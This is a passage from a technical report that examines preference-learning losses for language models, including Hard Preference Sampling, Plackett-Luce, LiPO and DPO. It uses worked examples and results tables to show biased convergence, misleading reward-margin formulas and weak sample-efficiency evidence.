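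Ranking methods by their bounds would also imply that splitting rankings into pairs beats both HPS and the full likelihood. The bound that Zhu and colleagues proved for split pairs does not contain n, so for long enough rankings it is lower than the bounds for the other two.

The HPS bound also gets worse as the number of responses grows. With α₀ = 1, going from 5 to 100 responses multiplies the bound by 23. But picking the best of 100 responses gives slightly more information about the rewards than picking the best of 5.

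For large datasets, the claim is false when rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, because no top-choice loss can then beat the full likelihood. With the weighting, HPS has the more basic problem that it generally converges to the wrong rewards.

### What the weighted loss converges to

The proof requires the slope of the loss to average zero at the true rewards. This holds for the unweighted top-choice loss because that loss is a likelihood, but a small calculation done for this report shows that it fails for the weighted loss.

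This example assumes that people choose the best of the three responses, with reward weights 4, 2 and 1, according to the Plackett-Luce model. It also assumes that the external reward model is perfect, so the estimated rewards equal the true ones. The table gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward of response 1, evaluated at the true rewards. Training raises this reward when the gradient is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive.

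| Response ranked first | Probability | Gradient, unweighted | Gradient, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/7 | −3/7 | −5/11 |
| 2 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 8/11 |
| 3 | 1/7 | 4/7 | 16/23 |
| Expected value | | 0 | 0.047 |

For the first entry in the last column, response 1 wins, so responses 2 and 3 have weights q of 2/3 and 1/3. Their weighted average is 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, and multiplying by n − 1 = 2 gives 10/3. Under the HPS formula, response 1 then has a winning probability of 4/(4 + 10/3) = 6/11, so the gradient is 6/11 − 1 = −5/11. The other entries are calculated the same way.

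The expected gradient of 0.047 means that training would move a model away from the true rewards even if it already had them. More data cannot fix this, because 0.047 is the average over unlimited data. The paper's final formula can also be read without the factor n − 1, which gives a larger gradient of about 0.089.

The winning probabilities also show that the loss is not a likelihood. At the true rewards with γ = 1, the HPS formula gives responses 1, 2 and 3 winning probabilities of 6/11, 5/22 and 3/23. These add up to about 90%, but they should add up to 100% because one of the three must win.

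Minimising the expected loss numerically gives the solution HPS would reach with unlimited data. Only ratios between the weights matter, so the table sets the weight of response 3 to 1.

| γ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (also the true weights) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.14 | 1.12 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 1 |

With γ = 1, the order is still correct, but the reward margin between the best and worst responses is 0.76 when it should be 1.39. With γ = 2, the worst response gets a higher reward than the second-best. With γ = 3, the worst response gets the highest reward.

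This happens because the weighting treats wins and losses differently. Response 3 gets full credit when it wins by chance, but when it loses to response 1, the penalty falls mostly on response 2, the harder rival. At γ = 3, response 3 then gets only 1/9 of the weight, so its many losses have little effect.

Drawing one dispreferred response per prompt changes the result again, because the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of an average. With γ = 1 and the factor n − 1 kept, the expected gradient in the example falls to about 0.014. With uniform sampling it is −0.060, so training would make the reward of response 1 too high. Pairing the top response with a uniformly random other one and applying the ordinary pairwise loss removes this bias. The expected gradient is then exactly zero at the true rewards, and training takes about the same compute.

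All of this depends on noise in the rankings. In the experiments by Zou and colleagues, an external reward model ranked the responses by score, so the highest-scoring response always came first, and a bad response could not win by chance and cause the reversal in the table. But the theorem does not cover this situation either, because its proof requires random outcomes. If the same response always wins, there are no finite true parameters for the estimate to approach. Human rankings contain this kind of noise, as the disagreements among the InstructGPT contractors show.

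### What the training times show

HPS saves a lot of computation. Zou and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model on four GPUs and reported these times.

| Method | GPU fine-tuning time (hours) |
|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce methods | 168.4 |
| HPS methods | 64.4 |
| Pairwise methods | 62.8 |

HPS took 62% less time than Plackett-Luce, which lowers GPU costs. Zou and colleagues write that this result "validates Theorem 1", but the theorem limits the error for a given number of prompts, not the running time, and a faster method can still need more data.

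The time saving seems to come almost entirely from using fewer responses in each update. The Plackett-Luce runs used five responses per prompt, while HPS and the pairwise methods used two. Dividing the training times by these numbers gives 33.7 hours per response for Plackett-Luce, 32.2 for HPS and 31.4 for the pairwise methods. Concentrating on hard responses adds little training time, but it does not cause the saving, since ordinary pairwise training is just as fast.

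The times cover only fine-tuning. Before that, the developers had to generate and score 100 responses to each prompt, using eight GPUs. Someone starting with only prompts would also need to count the time for this step, which could be long.

HPS may not learn more per GPU hour. When all responses have equal rewards, a full ranking of five holds 5.4 times as much information as one pairwise comparison, and the Plackett-Luce runs took 2.6 times as long as HPS. By this measure, the full ranking gives about twice as much information about the rewards per hour of training. This calculation assumes ideal Plackett-Luce data and may not hold for a fine-tuned language model, but it is a reason not to equate shorter training with more efficient learning.

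The experiments do not test sample efficiency directly either. Zou and colleagues varied the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 100 but did not plot accuracy against the number of prompts. Their main comparison also gave the methods different data, with HPS drawing its dispreferred response from 100 candidates while the Plackett-Luce methods had five responses per prompt.

### If only the top response matters

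A defender of HPS could reply that a language model should produce the best response, so the missing information about which of two bad responses is worse doesn't matter.

This is a reasonable goal, but it is not the target in Theorem 1, whose error measure counts every pair of responses, including pairs of dispreferred ones. The lower ranks can also help in judging the top response. In the example with weights 4, 2 and 1, the unweighted top-choice loss needs 40% more prompts than the full likelihood to estimate the reward margin between responses 1 and 2 equally well, and 90% more for the margin between responses 1 and 3. The order of responses 2 and 3 helps because it gives information about the margin between them, so comparing response 1 with either one also helps estimate its margin over the other.

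With a language model, the benefit could extend across prompts, because one function assigns rewards to all responses. Training on a judgement that one flawed answer is more accurate than another can help that function assign higher rewards to accurate answers on other prompts.

The reply helps the unweighted top-choice loss, which still converges to the right rewards and may be accurate enough. It helps the weighted version less, because with noisy rankings and γ = 3, the example ends with the wrong response at the top, the one mistake that is unacceptable for this goal.

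Concentrating on the hardest dispreferred response carries another risk, because that response may be a good answer that happened to rank second. *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* (2026) reports a related problem in recommender systems. It compares three ways of choosing the dispreferred item for DPO, scoring each on NDCG@5, which is higher when the correct item appears nearer the top of a list of five. A random item gave 0.0491, the hardest item (the one the model rated most likely) gave 0.0497, and an item drawn at random from a pool of likely items gave 0.0521. The paper attributes the weak result for the hardest item to false negatives, which are items that the user might have liked but had not yet chosen.

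HPS also draws its dispreferred response at random, so it resembles the third method when γ is moderate and approaches the second when γ is very large. The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody had judged the unchosen items in the recommender data, while HPS has a score for every response.

Zou and colleagues propose an extension of HPS for prompts with several good responses. If responses 1 and 2 are both acceptable, the developer adds two HPS losses, one that prefers response 1 over n − 1 rivals and one that prefers response 2 over n − 2 rivals. Response 2 is still a rival in the first loss, so that loss pushes it down even though it is acceptable. If the two losses have equal weight and γ = 0, their sum equals the first two terms of the Plackett-Luce negative log-likelihood.

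## When another loss can beat Plackett-Luce likelihood

Plackett-Luce likelihood is hard to beat when judges rank responses as the Plackett-Luce model describes, the policy can represent their rewards, and the developer wants to estimate those rewards. In real projects, at least one of these conditions often fails. Another loss can then do better, sometimes no matter how much data the developer collects. Experiments on language models provide some evidence for each of these exceptions, though many of the gains are small.

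### Unreliable lower ranks

Someone who ranks ten responses may choose the best one carefully and order the last five almost at random. The full likelihood treats both kinds of choice as evidence about the rewards. Suppose judges choose the best of three responses with weights 4, 2 and 1, as the model describes, but toss a coin to order the other two. With unlimited data, maximizing the full likelihood gives weights of about 2.2, 1.2 and 1, because it treats the coin tosses as evidence that the responses are similar in quality. The top-choice loss uses only the choice of best response, so it recovers 4, 2 and 1.

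Top-K likelihood keeps only the first K factors of the Plackett-Luce product. It equals the top-choice loss when K is 1 and the full likelihood when K is n. In *K-order Ranking Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025) combined it with the DPO reward to train models that rank films, books or products. They argue that users look only at the top of a list and that feedback on the rest is often imprecise.

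In one test, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and had it rank 20 films for each user: the user's most recent choice and 19 random films. The table also gives NDCG@10, which works like the earlier NDCG@5 but counts the first ten places.

| K | Chosen film ranked first | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.7% | 0.737 |
| 3 | 55.8% | 0.757 |
| 5 | 54.7% | 0.753 |
| 7 | 54.7% | 0.747 |
| 10 | 54.7% | 0.746 |
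| Set separately for each user | 55.8% | 0.762 |

The full likelihood scored the same as K = 10. The argument predicts a peak at a moderate K, but the evidence is weak. All these percentages are multiples of 1/95, which suggests that the test had only 95 users. If so, K = 3 beat the full likelihood by one user. The film data also contain only one real judgement per list, the film that the user chose.

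The product search test fits the argument better because each product has a relevance score on a four-level scale. The version that sets K for each query reached an NDCG@10 of 0.763 in that test, compared with 0.753 for the full likelihood and 0.748 for the top-choice loss.

Cai and colleagues also claim that top-K likelihood is more sample-efficient than the top-choice loss. Their evidence is a plot of the top item's implicit reward against training steps, which measures training speed, not the amount of data needed. Their proof that top-K likelihood has the better optimum assumes that top-choice training teaches the model nothing about the order of the other items. This assumption is false for Plackett-Luce data, because every item sometimes comes first. With unlimited data, both losses converge to the same rewards.

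### Wrong rankings

Cutting off the lower ranks does not help when the error is at the top. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, keep the full ranking but prepare for the possibility that it is wrong. They imagine an adversary who can move a share ρ of the probability from the observed ranking to any other, and they minimise the loss in the worst case. If L is the Plackett-Luce loss, this gives

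(1 − ρ) × L(observed ranking) + ρ × L(worst ranking)

The same formula can be written as the ordinary loss plus a correction, which is ρ times the difference between the two losses.

Ten responses have about 3.6 million possible rankings, but sorting them from lowest to highest current score always gives the worst one. All rankings share the same numerators in the Plackett-Luce product, so they differ only in the denominators, which are largest when the high-scoring responses stay in the list until the end. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the observed order 1, 2, 3 has a loss of 0.97 and the reverse order has a loss of 3.04. With ρ = 0.1, the robust loss is 1.17.

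The correction grows as the reward gaps widen, which keeps the model from becoming too certain. With two responses and ρ = 0.05, the robust loss is lowest when the preferred response has a 95% chance of winning, which is a reward margin of about 2.9. The ordinary loss on a single comparison keeps falling as the margin grows, so a wrong ranking does more damage under it than under the robust loss.

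Wu and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four scored responses per prompt. They corrupted some of the training rankings by swapping the two adjacent responses with the closest scores, or by moving a lower-ranked response to the top. They compared each model's ranking with clean rankings of new prompts, using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model.

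| Training rankings | Pairwise DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 40% with close neighbours swapped | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| All with close neighbours swapped | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| 40% with a wrong top response | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| All with a wrong top response | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

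With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss beat the ordinary likelihood in all four corrupted conditions but did worse on clean rankings. Two smaller models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, showed the same pattern. This consistency is good evidence for the mechanism.

Most of the gains are small, however. The paper gives two results for Qwen3-0.6B with clean rankings and ρ = 0.10, and they differ by 0.023. Only the gain in the table's last row is larger than that. The choice of ρ also matters a lot, since ρ = 0.10 did worse than the ordinary likelihood in every row. A developer who doesn't know how noisy the rankings are would have to use clean data to choose ρ.

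### Rankings from a reward model

The Plackett-Luce noise model fails differently when software produces the rankings. In the Hard Preference Sampling experiments, for example, the rankings come from sorting fixed scores from an external reward model. This gives the same order every time, so the likelihood keeps rising as the reward gaps grow, and no finite gaps maximise it.

The final margins then depend on when training stops and on how the policy generalises across prompts, not on how often one response beat another. The classical efficiency result does not cover this case because it assumes random choices. Ranking the same responses again does not help, because a reward model that scores a response wrongly will give it the same wrong score each time.

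Sorting also discards the distances between the scores, so a loss that uses them has more information than the Plackett-Luce likelihood. *Modeling Label Ambiguity for Neural List-Wise Learning to Rank* (2017), a paper on ranking documents, describes a simple method that uses these distances by drawing a new random ranking at every training step from the Plackett-Luce distribution that the scores define. If the scores match the weights 4, 2 and 1, the order 1, 2, 3 appears in about 38% of the steps, and the likelihood converges to the right margins.

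### Getting the top of the list right

The full likelihood treats the scores 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 as equivalent to 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, as Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, point out. Their loss, LiPO-λ, uses the scores and also has a different target, a measure from web search called discounted cumulative gain (DCG). If ψ is a response's score between 0 and 1, DCG is the sum over all responses of

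(2^ψ − 1) / log₂(1 + rank)

A good response therefore adds more when it is near the top. NDCG is the same measure divided by its highest possible value.

LiPO-λ applies the pairwise logistic loss to all pairs but weights each pair by the change in DCG if the two responses swapped places in the model's current ranking. If three responses have scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the model ranks them correctly, the weight is 0.17 for the top two, 0.04 for the bottom two, and 0.40 for the best and worst. These unequal weights break the consistency condition of Khetan and Oh, so LiPO-λ will not in general recover the true rewards from noisy human rankings, though a developer who only cares about the top of the list may accept that.

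For the main experiment, Liu, Qin and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from a 770-million-parameter model. An 11-billion-parameter reward model compared every pair of responses to a prompt, and each response's score was its average chance of winning. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering requests in a dialogue. The judge in the table is a separate language model that compared each output with a reference answer. Human raters picked the best of the three methods' outputs or declared a tie.

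| Loss | Summaries: judge's win rate | Summaries: human choice | Dialogue: judge's win rate | Dialogue: human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weights | 67.1% | 19% | 44.8% | 20% |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.1% | 16% | 43.3% | 20% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 40% | 47.9% | 27% |

The judge's results for summaries have 95% confidence intervals of about ±1 percentage point, so that gain is uncertain. The gain in dialogue is clearer, and human raters strongly favoured LiPO-λ for summaries. LiPO-λ also led when the reward model was the judge, but that comparison is less useful because the same model supplied the training scores.

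It is harder to tell why LiPO-λ won, because it used the scores while the other two losses used only the order. A smaller test removed this advantage by using human rankings of three responses without scores. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons with the reference answers and Plackett-Luce won 23.5%, a difference of only five or six of the 155 test prompts.

Other methods use a smooth version of NDCG as the loss. NDCG itself changes only when two responses swap places, so its gradient is almost always zero and cannot guide training. In *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024) replace each swap in a sorting procedure with a weighted average of the two scores, which changes gradually. They also replace the DPO reward with a length-adjusted log probability and add a margin that depends on rank, so comparing their method with Plackett-Luce does not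 isolate the effect of NDCG. In *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025) use another smooth approximation and report better results than earlier pairwise and listwise methods.

### A policy that cannot represent the rewards

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses. But a real language model has a limited number of parameters, and adjusting them for one response also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest rewards the policy can represent, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data.

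The example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so it gives all three equal probability. Any change in θ that makes response 1 more likely makes response 2 less likely, although both are better than response 3.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Response 1 usually wins, so DPO raises θ. With β = 1, DPO reaches θ = 1, and the policy gives the three responses probabilities of about 67%, 9% and 24%. Response 2, the best one, has become the least likely, and the average true reward has fallen from 1 to 0.85.

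The error here comes from the policy's shape and the mix of pairs, so it would remain even with unlimited comparisons in the same proportions. Statistical error, by contrast, comes from chance in the sample and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m. Changing the mix to equal numbers of all three pairs makes θ negative and raises the probability of the best response. Full rankings of the three responses also move θ in the right direction, since each one covers every pair, but the policy still cannot represent the true rewards exactly.

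Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty limits these numbers to changes that would not affect the policy chosen by reinforcement learning with the correct rewards. In the example, AuxDPO can add 1.5 to the implicit rewards of responses 1 and 2. The policy then only has to represent rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which it can do.

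Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's gain is large, but it does not prove that a limited policy caused DPO's lower score. AuxDPO adds two adjustable numbers for every training pair, and these could also help by absorbing noisy labels.

### Preferences that no reward can represent

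A larger policy cannot help if no set of rewards fits the preferences. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem for three responses by adding the log odds of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the sum is always zero.

The sum can differ from zero even when people agree on the order. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each two thirds of the time. Given the first two rates, the Bradley-Terry model requires A to beat C 80% of the time, so the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to ln 2 instead of zero. With equal numbers of each pair and unlimited data, the maximum-likelihood fit predicts 61% for the two neighbouring pairs and 72% for A against C. A different loss would produce a different compromise, which may suit the developer better.

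Wills and colleagues prove an upper bound on DPO's excess loss that separates three sources of error. A larger network reduces the error from limited capacity but can increase the sampling error, so adding parameters without adding data may not help. More data reduce the sampling error. The third error comes from preferences that do not fit any rewards, and neither a larger network nor more data reduces it. The theory excludes preferences that are completely certain, so it does not cover fixed rankings from a reward model.

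### How to run a learning curve

Learning curves can cross, so a loss that does better on a small dataset may do worse on a large one. Suppose loss A has an error of 0.02 + 2/√m and loss B has an error of 0.05 + 1/√m, where m is the number of prompts. With 400 prompts, B has the lower error, 0.10 against 0.12. With 10,000 prompts, A has the lower error, 0.04 against 0.06. The curves cross at about 1,100 prompts, and B's error never falls below 0.05.

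To find such a crossing, the developer should train a model with each loss on at least four or five dataset sizes, for example 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 prompts. Both losses should get the same prompts, responses and rankings at each size. If one loss also uses scores, the developer should report the scores as extra information or give them to both losses.

Equal tuning means giving each loss the same number of trials, not the same settings, because the best β, learning rate and training length can differ between losses and between dataset sizes. A new loss should not get additional trials for an extra setting, such as K or ρ. The developer should choose settings on validation prompts and keep the test prompts for the final comparison.

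Each point on the curve needs several runs with different random seeds and, at smaller dataset sizes, different random subsets of the data. Confidence intervals computed by resampling only the test prompts are too narrow because they leave out the variation between training runs.

Finally, the developer should compare all methods on the same outcome. Training losses and implicit rewards are unsuitable because their scale depends on the method. Accuracy on new human rankings would suit a claim about rewards, and win rate under a judge that did not label the training data would suit a claim about answers. The developer should report the data saving with a range showing how much it varies between runs.

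The language model experiments described here did not follow this procedure. Cai and colleagues varied K, Wu and colleagues varied the share of corrupted rankings, and Liu, Qin and colleagues varied the number of responses per prompt, but none varied the number of prompts. The simulation by Zhu and colleagues comes closest because it compared both estimators at several sample sizes, but it used artificial data to test the statistical theory, not language model training.

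## Defining and measuring a reward margin

The other common argument for a new loss is that it widens the reward margin. Researchers compute this margin in several ways, and the same two responses from the same model can have a margin of 30, 6, 0.6 or −0.2, depending on the formula. The choice of test pairs matters as much as the formula.

### Four formulas

The formulas apply different rewards to a preferred response y⁺ and a dispreferred response y⁻.

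An external reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. If r is that number, the margin is

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

This formula does not include the policy, so an external reward model gives a fixed pair of responses the same margin before and after the policy's training. The margin therefore describes the data. To learn about the policy, the developer has to score responses that the policy generates.

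The DPO margin is the difference between two implicit rewards:

β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) )

R-DPO is a version of DPO that discourages long answers. Its inventors, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, add a length term to the margin inside the loss:

DPO margin + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|)

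Here |y| is the length of a response in tokens (words or pieces of words), and α is a small positive constant.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and average the log probability over the tokens:

(β / |y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β / |y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | x)

The SimPO loss also subtracts a target margin from this difference.

### One pair, six margins

Suppose the preferred response has 50 tokens, with a log probability of −40 under the trained model and −42 under the reference model. The dispreferred response has 100 tokens, with log probabilities of −70 and −66.

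| Margin | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability, no reference model | −40 − (−70) | 30 |
| DPO, unscaled | (−40 + 42) − (−70 + 66) | 6 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.1 × 6 | 0.6 |
| "R-DPO" as Zou and colleagues report it | 6 − 0.01 × (50 − 100) | 6.5 |
| R-DPO loss, β = 0.1, α = 0.01 | 0.6 + 0.01 × (50 − 100) | 0.1 |
| SimPO, β = 2 | 2 × (−40/50) − 2 × (−70/100) | −0.2 |

Training raised the log probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowered that of the dispreferred response by 4, so the unscaled DPO margin is 6. The model's odds of producing the preferred response over the dispreferred one are now about 400 (e⁶) times the reference model's.

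The SimPO margin is negative because the trained model gives tokens in the preferred response a slightly lower probability (a geometric mean of 45%) than tokens in the dispreferred one (50%). The margin was −0.36 under the reference model, so training improved it but did not make it positive.

The two length-corrected margins move in opposite directions. Park and colleagues start from reinforcement learning with a penalty of α per token. Solving for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives the implicit reward plus α|y|. When people prefer the longer response, its length accounts for part of the preference, so the policy's probabilities need to change less. Zou and colleagues instead subtract the length term, which lowers the reward of the longer response. The preferred response is shorter here, so their margin rises from 6 to 6.5, while the margin in the R-DPO loss falls from 0.6 to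 0.1.

The strength of the correction also differs. With β = 0.1, an α of 0.01 in the R-DPO loss amounts to 0.1 per token on the unscaled margin, ten times the coefficient that Zou and colleagues use. Readers should therefore check both the sign and the scale of any "R-DPO margin".

### Scale

Under the DPO loss, a scaled margin of 0.6 implies a 65% chance that the preferred response wins a comparison. Using the unscaled margin of 6 in the same formula would give 99.8%.

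The margins in the Hard Preference Sampling experiments are not multiplied by β, which was 0.1. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that people judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, DPO with Hard Preference Sampling had an average margin of 2.72, compared with 0.35 for ordinary pairwise DPO. For single pairs with these margins, the preferred response's predicted chances of winning are 57% and 51%, a much less striking difference.

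Zou and colleagues also describe the rise from −0.795, the margin of DPO with the Plackett-Luce loss, to 2.723 as a 442% improvement. With their length term included, the same comparison gives 241%. Percentages are misleading here because the baseline is negative. A better baseline of −0.1 would have given a larger percentage, more than 2,800%.

A smaller β requires a larger unscaled margin for the same predicted chance of winning, so comparing unscaled margins between runs with different values of β favours the run with the smaller β.

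### The reference model

DPO margins start at zero and measure how much the model has changed. A margin without the reference model measures which response is more likely under the current model, so the two margins can have opposite signs. Meng and colleagues trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback and found that, in almost half of the training pairs with a positive DPO margin, the preferred response had a lower average log probability than the rejected one.

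In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) consider the comparison without the reference model more important in practice, because users receive responses drawn from the trained model's own probabilities. They show that the two measures can disagree because, if the reference model gives the dispreferred response a log probability c higher than the preferred one, the trained model favours the preferred response only once the unscaled DPO margin exceeds c.

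In the example, the reference model already favours the preferred response by 24. If the judge had chosen the 100-token response instead, the DPO margin would have to grow from 0 to 24 before the model favoured that response. With β = 0.1, the loss on this pair would have to fall from 0.69 to below 0.09. Between those values, the DPO margin would be positive while the model still favoured the wrong response.

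### Length

Each extra token lowers a response's total log probability, so a margin based on totals favours short responses. This accounts for most of the 30 in the first row of the table. Chen and colleagues tested four preference-trained chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. Ranking each pair by total log probability put the preferred response first in only 40–42% of cases, which is worse than guessing. Ranking by average log probability per token raised this to 53–54%, slightly better than guessing.

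Training on totals can also make a model write too much. When the preferred response is the longer one, the model has to raise that response's probability a lot to overcome the disadvantage of its length. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging from SimPO, the model began to produce long, repetitive text. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions, fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

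The log ratio in DPO removes part of the length effect, because the reference model's log probability also falls as a response gets longer. On held-out responses, Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between length and average log probability, which would be 0 if the two were unrelated. The correlation was 0.34 for SimPO, 0.59 for DPO and 0.82 for SimPO without averaging.

### The choice of pairs

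When a prompt has several dispreferred responses, the margin depends on what the developer compares the preferred response with. Suppose the preferred response has a reward of 2 and the others have rewards of 1.8, 0 and −4. The margin is 0.2 against the hardest dispreferred response, 2.7 against the average and 6 against the worst. Pairs of the best and worst response, like those used for LLM-jp-4, give the widest margin but do not show whether the model can reject a response that is almost as good as the preferred one.

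"Hardest" is also ambiguous. In the margin theorem by Zou and colleagues, the hardest response is the dispreferred one with the highest implicit reward, which can change during training, but their experiments always use the response ranked second. If the trained model gives a higher implicit reward to the response ranked fifth than to the one ranked second, the measured margin misses the failure the theorem addresses.

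The margin on held-out pairs is a better test than the margin on training pairs, which a model can widen by memorising the responses. But the held-out margin can still miss problems in the model's own answers, because the people or models that wrote the held-out responses may write quite differently from the trained model.

Park and colleagues found such a problem with length. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on HH-RLHF and on summaries of Reddit posts. In HH-RLHF, the preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the dispreferred ones 75.7, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long. The implicit reward had little or no relation to length on the datasets' responses, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on the models' own answers.

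The main text of the Hard Preference Sampling paper does not state which pairs the reported margins come from. If all the methods used the same pairs, subtracting the length term should lower every method's average margin by the same amount. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the subtraction lowers the margin by about 0.61 for eight of the 15 methods. For the other seven, the effect ranges from a decrease of 0.73 to an increase of 0.89. Either the pairs differed between methods or the table contains errors, so its margins are hard to compare.

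### Ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, meaning the preferred response gets the higher reward. It depends on the other choices but not on the scale of the rewards, so β does not affect a given model's score. Chen and colleagues use the term only for probabilities without a reference model and call the DPO version reward accuracy.

A model can have a high average margin and still rank many pairs wrongly. If 40 pairs have a margin of 5 and 60 pairs have a margin of −0.5, the average is 1.7, but the ranking accuracy is 40%. Another model with a margin of 0.3 on every pair has a much lower average but a ranking accuracy of 100%.

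Real margins can be just as uneven. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) plots the SimPO margins of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. Most training pairs had margins close to zero, so a small group with large margins could dominate the average.

Chen and colleagues followed individual pairs during DPO training on HH-RLHF. They sorted 1,000 training pairs by whether the model gave the preferred response the higher probability, before and during training. The loss fell steadily, but the DPO margin grew mostly on pairs the model had ordered correctly from the start. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had originally ordered wrongly. They repeated the experiment with three models and three random seeds each, but on the same dataset.

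High ranking accuracy does not guarantee good answers either. In the same work, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. As the model's weights moved further from the reference model's, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

### How well implicit rewards rank unseen responses

An implicit reward is a useful measure of quality only if it also ranks new responses correctly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit rewards with external reward models. Both kinds started from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and were trained on the same data with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The table gives their average ranking accuracy.

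| Training data | Test pairs | External | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Unseen pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Unseen pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

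External reward models did better when the new responses resembled the training data in meaning but used different words. Implicit rewards did better on mathematics and code after training on general chat, which is an exception to the usual pattern.

Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how each reward depends on words. An external reward model scores a response from an internal representation of the whole text. This representation reflects meaning, so a paraphrase tends to get a similar score. An implicit reward adds up the log ratios of specific tokens. Making "yes" more likely at some point in a response makes its alternatives less likely, including synonyms such as "certainly".

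This effect can be strong. In a small experiment, models learned to prefer four responses that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement. External and implicit rewards both ordered the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the external reward models were still right every time, but the implicit reward margin had the correct sign only about 2% of the time, even though training had widened it on the original wording.

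Razin and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the model must also learn to write good responses. They used a puzzle whose answer is a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once, which is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit rewards distinguished correct from incorrect answers in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the 98.0% for external reward models. Yet the language models that supplied the implicit rewards did not generate a single correct answer.

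This evidence counts against the rival explanation, and it also limits what we can infer about a model's behaviour from its margin. With β = 0.1, a model can give every correct answer a scaled margin of 0.6 over every incorrect one even if training makes correct answers at most e⁶ (about 400) times as likely. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model may still need more than two million attempts to produce one.

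The same study also measures the width of the margins as the absolute difference between two rewards, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. This width is relevant to reinforcement learning, which can stall when the rewards are too similar. Because the difference is absolute, it does not depend on which response won. On mathematics and code, the external reward models trained on UltraFeedback had the wider margin, 0.81 against 0.73, but the lower accuracy.

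Lambert and colleagues tested publicly available models on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Of the 20 highest-scoring models, four have "DPO" in their names. On test sets from older preference datasets, these four scored 50–56%, while reward models trained as classifiers scored 71–75%. The models differed in size and training data, so the type of reward may not explain the whole gap. The test set also had a large effect: Tulu 2, a 70-billion-parameter DPO model, scored 52.8% on the older datasets and 97.5% on the benchmark's basic chat pairs.

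### What training software logs and what a report should state

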